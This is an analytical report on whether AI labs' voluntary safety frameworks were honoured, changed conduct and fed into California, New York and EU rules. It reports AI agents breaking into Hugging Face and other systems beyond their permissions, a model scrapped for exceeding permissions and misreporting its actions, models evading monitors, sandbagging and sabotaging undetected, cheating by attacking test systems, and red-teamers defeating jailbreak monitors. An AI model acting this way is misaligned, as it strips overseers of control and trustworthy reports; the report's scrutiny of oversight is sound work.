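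Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and called it its most intelligent model, which put it within the commitment's scope. The model card came out about three weeks later, when members of the public were already using the model, and critics said it lacked detail. Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it had planned to publish the card once the model was generally available. The commitment set no publication deadline, so Google could argue that it had kept it, but a safety report is most useful before people get access. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over this release. Google said it was meeting them.

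OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. This was defensible, since OpenAI already had more capable reasoning models, but it also shows how a company can control its own duties by deciding how to classify a model. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework was still in force at the release, and OpenAI replaced it the next day.

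These two cases, and xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model report, date from 2025. Since then, OpenAI has published system cards for its biggest releases, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the day each model came out.

A system card published promptly can still need correcting. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company expanded the card's discussion of what the alignment tests could not show six days after the model's release, adding that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable. The log also records a correction later that month to health scores that had come from a misconfigured test.

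### Lapses that Anthropic reported itself

In October 2024, when it issued version 2.0 of its RSP, Anthropic also reviewed how well it had followed version 1.0. It found that it had fallen short of the full letter of the policy in four ways:

- It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced the tests of autonomy named in the policy with others. One reading of the policy required it to amend the text first.
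- Some tests left out basic ways of getting a better performance from the model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the required safety margin, a "buffer" meant to leave room for sixfold scaling before a model reached the threshold.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed at most minimal risk to the safety of its models. That is easy to believe of the three days, which its staff used to improve the tests. The third lapse matters more because it could have made a model look safer than it was, and nobody outside the company could have seen that the tests were weak. Anthropic thought it had probably not underestimated its models by much and said it was now tracking such gaps.

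Anthropic responded to the other three lapses by changing its policy. It doubled the interval between tests to six months, clarified the rule on replacing tests, and added a note that it could not yet predict the safety margin with confidence. Each change can reasonably be defended, but with all three in place, a later check of Anthropic's adherence would have found fewer breaches even if its conduct had stayed the same.

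Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, since outsiders would probably never have learned of most of it. The company has since made internal reporting easier. A policy it gave staff in February 2026 and published in March lets them ask informally whether something might violate the RSP.

Anthropic has also kept at least one promise that took substantial work. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

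### OpenAI's coding model

The most serious public allegation of a breach concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's framework called for protections at that level against customers who might misuse the model and against the model itself, in case it deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities while the company was using it internally. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the protections against the model itself. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the allegation five days after the release.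 A breach could be unlawful because California had begun in January to require large developers to follow their own frameworks.

OpenAI replied that it had complied. It had already written in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could seem to require these safeguards for any internal use of a High cybersecurity model. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when such a model could also work independently over long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed.

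The evidence for that last judgement is weak. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. In the same card, it described the model's cybersecurity results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that the model was still making progress on hard tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks without help.

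OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. It assumed that the model had a High level of cybersecurity ability because it could not rule this out, but it assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it could not measure autonomy properly. Assuming that the model had autonomy would have required safeguards that OpenAI did not have ready. By its own account, OpenAI only monitored internal use after the fact, so it could not prevent harm in the way that a formal case for internal safety would need.

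The dispute is therefore about what the framework meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. OpenAI's concession about the impression the documents gave supports him. The company also could have amended the framework beforehand, but instead announced its narrower reading in the release document for the model that the broader reading would have covered. OpenAI probably broke its framework as an ordinary reader would have understood it, though perhaps not as its staff did.

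No public ruling appears to have settled the matter. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

To test its safeguards against misuse, OpenAI hired people to attack the monitor that was meant to block dangerous requests. In 1,375 hours, they found six methods that defeated it on every example they were given. Britain's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a method that worked on 78 per cent of a set of forbidden requests when it could try each one up to 200 times. OpenAI still concluded that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk, because it expected other layers of protection to catch the people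 responsible. That may be right, but the framework sets no maximum failure rate, so nobody can say whether these results amount to a breach.

OpenAI has said that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on an internal cybersecurity test. The company believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, which implies that the test ran without them. The incident shows that a company can protect the public version of a model while leaving a more dangerous gap in its safeguards for internal use, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its framework, in July or in February.

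### The first models at the Critical level

GPT-6.2 Astra is the hardest recent test of whether companies keep their commitments, because OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI released the model on 17 November 2026, after shelving an intermediate version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI also rated the model High for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement.

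A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had not yet decided which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, and it promised to halt further development until it had specified them.

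OpenAI first faced this rule with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its own statements give the following sequence:

- 7 August 2026: it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet its new security requirements.
- 28 August: it restarted the large training run that it had been holding back.
- 1 September: it announced that Astra was Critical, described the safeguards that such a model needed, and declared that Astra's were sufficient for release.
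- 3 September: it released GPT-6 Astra.

The new measures were substantial, if OpenAI's description is accurate. OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of the model and restricted access to them. It monitored every use in which an Astra model could operate tools, and the monitors could call in staff to stop the work. A new version had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and its use was then restricted for a period. These rules apply to models based on Astra generally. OpenAI also limited public access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

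Whether this satisfied the promise to halt depends on when the promise took effect. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, when it could no longer rule out the Critical level, and resumed only after specifying the safeguards. It stopped only part of the work. But the framework's rule applied to models that had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI first said that Astra had reached it on 1 September, in the same announcement in which it called the safeguards sufficient. By the company's account, it never knew it had a Critical model without adequate protection. Outsiders can't check this, because they don't know when the evidence became strong enough to classify Astra as Critical or when the safeguards were ready.

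They can check the rating a little better. On 1 December the AI Security Institute reported that both Astra models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results as a sign of rapid progress since April, when the institute reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

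GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model that OpenAI had rated only High, never succeeded. The test therefore gives some support to both of OpenAI's decisions, though no simulation can fully show what a model would do against many real systems. The simulated network had no security team watching it, and a set-up mistake gave the models a head start.

The institute tested what the models could do with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't show whether OpenAI's protections work. It is evidence only that OpenAI did not understate the danger. A funder could easily mistake it for proof that OpenAI released a hacking tool or that the company followed its framework.

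Most of the evidence about the safeguards comes from OpenAI. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When instructed to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. This is important because OpenAI's protection for internal use relies partly on those monitors.

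Outsiders did examine one set of safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, those for biology, before release. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. SecureBio (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening when OpenAI had turned off the separate classifiers. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request. With all the public product's safeguards on, the model had refused these requests throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

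This is a modest result, but the other cases lack this kind of evidence. An outside group found a weakness, and OpenAI corrected it while there was still time. No similar public test exists for the protections the Critical rating required, especially those on OpenAI's internal use of the model.

### Which promises companies keep

Companies most often keep their promises to publish something and to describe what their models can do. OpenAI's recent system cards, Anthropic's sabotage report and the White House scores fit this pattern, although Google's late card shows that companies don't always keep even easy promises on time. OpenAI and Anthropic have also applied a higher risk level when they were unsure, OpenAI for both GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, and Anthropic when it activated ASL-3.

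The record is worse or unknown for security and for controls on models inside the company. Halts are the rarest. The clearest example is OpenAI's partial stop in August 2026, and even then, almost the only evidence that OpenAI did what its framework required is its own account.

These cases can't show how often companies keep their commitments, because nobody has counted how many commitments came due and the known lapses come mostly from companies that publish a lot. Anthropic's four failures in 2024 are known because Anthropic documented them, and the Midas Project built its case against OpenAI from documents OpenAI had published. A company with a vague framework and no system cards would give critics almost nothing to compare, so it would look better than either company in a simple count of known breaches.

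The ranking of promises has a similar weakness. Publishing a report costs much less than securing model weights against a capable government, and anyone can check that it was done, while almost nobody can check the security. Companies may keep promises to publish more often because they cost less or because people are watching. They may also keep both kinds equally well and get credit only for the one outsiders can check. The available cases are too few and too similar to tell these explanations apart.

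## Did the frameworks change what companies do?

A company that promises only what it already planned to do can keep every promise in its framework without changing its behaviour. To credit a framework with changing a company's behaviour, a funder would want to find at least one safeguard that would be missing or clearly weaker without the framework. The best-documented candidate is Anthropic's safeguard against its model helping with chemical and biological weapons, which the company switched on in May 2025 when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.

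### The classifiers against biological weapons

Karnofsky claims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on this subject better than they would "in the absence of something very much like the RSP". Anthropic's researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, the company's filters for requests and answers, largely because the RSP put pressure on them to make jailbreaks harder. He concedes that they might have found something better to do, but notes that the project was fairly quick.

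Karnofsky puts at least as much weight on coordination. A good classifier protects nobody until many other people in the company have done their part:

- Engineers have to build it into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap, and update them whenever the classifier changes.
- Someone has to deal with customers whose harmless work the classifier blocks, and decide which of them get an exemption.
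- Other companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms have to run the same classifiers and follow the same basic rules.

The people whose work affects how easily Anthropic's models can be jailbroken report to different managers, have other priorities and disagree about what is dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without the Responsible Scaling Policy, some of them would have taken jailbreaks seriously and others would not, and the models would have stayed easy to jailbreak because so many things have to go right. With the policy, everyone knew that the company had publicly declared the goal of preventing jailbreaks and that its leaders supported it. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions across the company and met regularly with many departments.

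Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it had met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky, who worked on it, says that gathering information for it showed staff where their defences were weakest. He says that since then, when someone proposes an exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues often point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. This is the most persuasive detail in his account, because it describes how a published document can affect an ordinary decision months later.

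How much protection the classifiers provide is less clear. Karnofsky gives no success rates. In the comments on his post, Oliver Habryka estimated that jailbreaking any current model takes about ten hours' work, which would barely inconvenience someone serious about building a biological weapon. Habryka thought Anthropic might still have met its ASL-3 commitment, but he wouldn't have listed the classifiers as a success. He said he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question. In a post reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei has since said that Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. So the safeguards catch some people, but Amodei's examples can't show how many others got through.

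*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes another gap in the classifiers' coverage, which the company disclosed in August. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, but Anthropic says many of those vendors could not have screened out even its lower tier of biological attacker. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so anyone looking for suspicious conversations afterwards had to return to the raw transcripts.

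Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences. Only 62 had neither explanation, though that count depends on how well Claude Sonnet 5 identified dangerous conversations.

This was a failure of the coordination that Karnofsky praised. The classifiers were still off for contractors when he published his account in February 2026, the same day Anthropic announced that ASL-3 had proved feasible. The lapse is consistent with his claim that the RSP produced the classifiers, but it suggests that the pressure to use them was stronger for the public product than for less visible ways of accessing the same models.

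The classifiers' narrow scope somewhat supports his claim. Anthropic built its strongest filters for a few uses that the RSP treated as catastrophic risks. A company worried mainly about bad publicity would probably have spread its effort over more of the things that embarrass AI companies. But the narrow scope is also a reason to doubt the work's value. Karnofsky wonders whether moderate protection on a wider range of subjects would have been better, and is "pretty uncertain" that the goal deserved all the energy it received.

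### Security of model weights

Karnofsky calls the RSP's effect on security mixed. The ASL-3 standard prompted a concerted effort across Anthropic, which expanded its security capacity more aggressively, focused more on protecting model weights, and worked especially hard to limit how fast data could leave its systems. Weights are very large files, so a thief who can copy them only slowly has to go unnoticed for longer.

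He thinks the extra capacity was good and the limits on data were a reasonable bet. But he worries that the focus on weights led Anthropic to neglect what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the small improvements that help against many kinds of attack. He accepts some of the blame because he had emphasised weight security himself.

Five months later, Anthropic failed at this more ordinary kind of security. On 30 July 2026 it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for a test, and a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness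 to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Nobody has shown that Anthropic's work on model weights caused this lapse, and the faulty environment belonged to someone else. Still, the lapse illustrates the tradeoff Karnofsky had in mind. Security staff have limited time, so a funder who credits a framework with a new protection should subtract the value of whatever those staff would otherwise have done.

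The RSP's influence also weakened when its targets became too hard. Karnofsky says the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared when Anthropic turned to ASL-4. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste effort, or they could improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon. He concludes that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

### Evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

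Anthropic says some other companies have added classifiers for biological weapons "in a similar vein" to its own. It doesn't name them, and it counts this among its own policy's successes, so the statement is weak evidence that any other company's framework changed that company's behavior.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is better evidence that the frameworks changed what companies do. OpenAI's framework already required it to specify safeguards for a Critical model, and it did so within four weeks of finding that it might have one. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, so the company would have had reason to tighten its controls even without the framework.

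GPT-5.3-Codex is evidence against the frameworks changing what companies do, because OpenAI interpreted an awkward requirement narrowly and released the model. OpenAI's framework therefore seems to have changed what the company did in the other case, but only how it interpreted the requirement in this one.

There is even less evidence about Google DeepMind. It presented the safeguards in the second version of its framework partly as recommendations for the whole industry, so it is hard to tell which ones it adopted because of the document. No insider at either company appears to have published an account as detailed as Karnofsky's. The effect may be just as large at these companies, but outsiders have little way of knowing.

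### Whether a framework has ever stopped a release

The clearest effect a framework could have would be to make a company hold back a model it would otherwise release. Several decisions in 2026 come close, but it is doubtful that a framework played a part in most of them.

| Decision | Known reasons | Part played by the framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, August | Possible Critical cybersecurity ability; the Hugging Face break-in | Substantial, but not the only cause |
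| Anthropic keeps an internal model, Model 2, unreleased, August | None confirmed | Unknown |
| OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | Unclear, probably indirect at most |
| Anthropic delays the main training of its next model, November | More time to build safeguards | Doubtful, since the RSP no longer had a general pause commitment |

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August Risk Report and has no plans to release it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests several plausible reasons, such as that the model could be too specialised for general use or too dangerous, or that Anthropic could be worried that releasing it would speed up other developers. A funder can't count the lack of a release as a success for the RSP without knowing the reason for it.

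OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other tested how it reported its own actions.

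These results don't correspond directly to the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, which measure what a model can do. If GPT-6.1 Astra had the same abilities as GPT-6 Astra but lied more often, it would have fallen into the same risk categories. The framework may still have mattered indirectly if OpenAI extended to public releases the alignment tests that its Critical safeguards already required before internal use, but no public statement appears to confirm this.

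OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. It planned to use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Customers would not want a coding agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, especially if its main selling point was working alone. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only that month, so it still had a strong model to sell, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. After the Hugging Face break-in, it also knew what an agent could do outside its permitted scope.

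Most likely, OpenAI's leaders saw bad alignment results soon after a serious incident and decided that the model was not good enough to release. They could have decided this without a Preparedness Framework. A funder should count the decision as evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up a release for safety, but not that its framework made it do so.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises the decision but argues that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. His objection also matters for frameworks, because a published rule that stopped the release would let outsiders expect OpenAI to hold back the next model with similar results, whereas leaders who relied on their own judgement could decide differently next time.

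Mowshowitz expects both Anthropic and OpenAI to put their own judgement ahead of their frameworks' thresholds. He thinks they will change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and will treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it hasn't. He considers both companies' recent release decisions good given what they knew at the time. If he is right, good behaviour at these companies is only weak evidence that their frameworks work.

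### Other reasons for the same conduct

Company leaders don't always credit their frameworks. Amodei, for example, wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic has strong biological safeguards because it had seen attempts at misuse and worrying results in trials of how much its models help people. This differs from Karnofsky's explanation, although both could be right. The RSP required Anthropic to look for dangerous abilities. It also set out in advance what should follow if Anthropic couldn't rule them out, so the policy may have taken effect through the worrying trial results. But a company without a framework might also have reacted to such results.

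The two accounts also give different impressions of the cost. In February, Anthropic said it had implemented the ASL-3 safeguards at "reasonable costs" to its operations. Amodei lists the biological safeguards among steps that were very costly commercially. The cost matters because a company is more likely to take a cheap precaution without being pushed. If Amodei's description is closer to the truth, the RSP had more resistance to overcome and could have contributed more.

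Fear of lawsuits is another possible motive, since a company whose model helped someone start an epidemic could face ruinous claims. California's law on frontier developers can't explain the first classifiers, because it took effect in January 2026, about eight months after Anthropic switched them on. A more general fear of liability could explain them, but neither Karnofsky nor Amodei gives it as the reason.

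Customer demand probably worked both for and against the classifiers. Some large buyers may prefer a supplier with a reputation for being careful. But Karnofsky describes customers who complained about false alarms and asked for exemptions, which suggests that those who noticed the classifiers often wanted them scaled back. Their complaints make it more plausible that something other than demand kept the classifiers in place.

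It is harder to separate the framework's effect from that of staff pressure. Anthropic employs many people who worry about catastrophic risks, and they might have pushed for classifiers under any policy. Karnofsky says RSPs have most of their effect through employees who take them seriously. He expects commitments to have little or no effect at a company that has little interest in reducing risk and adopted them to look good. The RSP may have helped worried employees at Anthropic get their way by giving them a common target, but the same document might do little at a company without such employees.

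Companies also change their practices in response to incidents. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which their models misbehaved. Anthropic presented its August changes to security and alignment as a response to such incidents. A funder that compared Anthropic's practices before and after it adopted the RSP would wrongly credit the policy with these changes.

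There is no good comparison group for separating these causes. Every leading American developer has a framework. Mistral and DeepSeek have not published one, but they differ from Anthropic in size, staff, customers and governments, so weaker safeguards there would not show what Anthropic would have done without the RSP.

That leaves Karnofsky's testimony as the main evidence. He helped to invent the policy, and because he led the rewrite that removed the general pause commitment, he has a particular reason to say that most of the policy's force came from a publicly declared goal rather than the threat of a pause. But he also volunteers that the security work may have been misdirected and that the classifiers may not have been worth the effort. His account is credible enough to support the conclusion that the RSP probably gave Anthropic stronger biological safeguards than it would otherwise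 have had, but it can't show how much stronger, or whether other frameworks had a similar effect.

### Whether the changes made anyone safer

Even a safeguard that exists because of a framework may not reduce risk by much. The biological classifiers help only if a model's advice would turn a failed attack into a successful one and the attacker can't get equally good advice elsewhere. Anthropic's trials left the size of the risk unclear, so nobody can say how much the classifiers reduced it.

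The RSP had less influence on how Anthropic handled misalignment. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) that the policy had so far taken effect mainly to address misuse by people. They wrote the report, which covers misaligned models, as practice for duties the RSP might later impose, and METR reviewed it. The policy thus led Anthropic to examine and disclose a danger before it was required to. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the later Risk Reports but now thinks they reveal a good deal that Anthropic could have kept private.

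METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows what such disclosure can achieve. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

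The reason for the low risk matters. Suppose a misaligned model would succeed in one of every 1,000 attempts to cause a disaster, and safeguards stop half of the attempts that would succeed. The safeguards reduce the chance of disaster per attempt from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, but most of the safety comes from the model's incompetence. If a later model would succeed half the time, the same safeguards would leave a 25 per cent chance per attempt. The company has changed its conduct in both cases, but only the first model is fairly safe.

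Anthropic's argument has a similar weakness. In the misalignment section of its Risk Report, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without getting caught. Mowshowitz points out that many of the report's other claims would fail if this one were false, as the report acknowledges. He also questions whether Anthropic would notice trouble, since it discovered the summer's break-ins by its models only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests.

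METR's finding concerns misaligned models, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic's safeguards are useless, and it provides little evidence about classifiers that block a person seeking help with a pathogen. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

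METR has reached similar results on the risk that AI will automate research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate concern, but the redactions mean that readers must take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

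More access would not solve the whole problem. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A company can report good results on alignment tests without knowing whether training taught the model to behave well or only to pass the tests. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. A future model could therefore be capable enough to be dangerous while the company continued to call the risk low in its Risk Report.

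## Did voluntary frameworks help to produce binding rules?

The advocates of 2023 did not think voluntary frameworks would be enough and expected much of the benefit to come through later regulation. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have since called for the developers of the most capable models to have a safety framework.

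Williams and Freund call the companies' frameworks a foundation for regulation in all three places. Anthropic makes a similar claim, and says that encouraging rules of this kind was "exactly what our RSP had set out to do". But the rules took over some parts of the frameworks much more readily than others:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a framework | Yes, published | Yes, published | Yes, sent to the EU's AI Office |
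| Follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent | Within 72 hours | Yes, with deadlines that depend on the harm |
| Capability thresholds | The company chooses | The company chooses | The company chooses |
| Specific safeguards | None | None | Some security measures, or equivalents |
| Duty to stop if risk is too high | None | None | Yes, by the company's own criteria |
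| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed December 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Published July 2025; the EU can fine companies under the law behind it from August 2026 |

### How California got its law

California is the best place to look for the frameworks' influence, because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, tried twice to pass an AI safety bill there. His first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to write and carry out comprehensive safety protocols before training a model, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. It would also have made large companies liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the group's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had vetoed, but left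 out any serious discussion of liability.

In July 2025, Wiener expanded SB 53 to include a duty to publish and follow safety policies. A press release on his California Senate website points out that leading developers had already promised to test their models and set up safety protocols, and says the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Encode AI, one of the three groups that sponsored the bill, named the companies as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

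This is direct evidence that the companies' promises influenced the law, though it comes from people who wanted the bill to pass. The sponsors had a reason to stress the bill's resemblance to those promises, because it is easier to ask legislators to make companies keep their promises than to impose something new. They may have had in mind the pledges that companies made at the White House and in Seoul as well as the frameworks.

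The text of the law supports the sponsors' account. As reproduced by Counsel Stack, it requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds. It must also cover safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company. These are roughly the section headings of an RSP. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, much as the Seoul signatories had agreed to give reasons if they changed their approach.

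The duty to report incidents is less closely connected to the frameworks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to a second California Legislature analysis. None of the five parts of METR's model policy included reporting accidents to a government.

SB 53 leaves companies to decide what level of ability is dangerous, what safeguards a dangerous model needs, and when they must stop. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired one of the committees that approved the bill, said that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them. The legislature states in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the aim is more transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

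For a time the bill would also have required outside audits. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that Bauer-Kahan's committee voted nine to none for a version that included them. The audit requirement was still there on 20 August, when the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) described the bill's "reporting and auditing requirements". After amendments on 5 September, the California Legislature's digest listed frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but no audits. Newsom signed the bill later that month.

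### Why the laws stop where they do

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that a requirement to "have an RSP-ish policy" makes up a substantial part of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing. He doesn't think any government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. His explanation is that the law can much more easily require what AI developers already do than what none of them do. He says the policymakers he has dealt with care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without unduly slowing the industry.

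California's experience fits his explanation fairly well. By mid-2025, the largest developers all published frameworks, but few had regular outside audits of their safety work. The final bill kept the requirement to publish a framework and dropped the audit requirement. But technology companies were lobbying against the bill, so the audit requirement may have failed because companies disliked it, regardless of how many already had audits. The two explanations are hard to separate, since companies tend not to do things they dislike.

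Something similar happened in New York, where the legislature first passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after agreeing on changes that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's. The frameworks therefore influenced New York's law partly through California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom had presented his state's law as a blueprint for others, and New York largely followed it.

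Europe is a partial exception to Karnofsky's rule. The EU's binding AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice describes one accepted way to do so. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, and not go ahead with a model whose risk isn't acceptable. This is an if-then commitment backed by law, and it is closer to METR's original idea than anything in the American laws.

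It still falls far short of a government-imposed pause, because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which outside graders found to be the weakest part of the frameworks. A company can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, and try to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

Karnofsky has changed his strategy to match his explanation. He used to hope that if companies agreed an ambitious safety regime would be desirable in principle, governments would be more likely to create one. He now puts more weight on getting companies to adopt many precautions that don't slow them down, so that the law can gradually require them. This is more realistic, but regulation would tend to follow industry practice, so the burdensome measures that no company will adopt alone would come last, even though they most need a law. He still wants RSPs to recommend stronger measures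 for the whole industry, because he accepts that the political climate may change.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

Before 2026, a company that broke its framework risked embarrassment, but in California it now also risks a civil penalty, which only the attorney general can seek (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The maximum of $1 million per violation is small for a large AI company, but an investigation could also force the company to hand over internal documents and would attract bad publicity.

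Legal enforcement gives a company a reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to make fewer of them. In 2024, Anthropic narrowly missed a three-month deadline for tests. If that deadline had been part of a framework under SB 53, the delay could have violated state law. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise to test "periodically", and perhaps not to publish its shortcomings.

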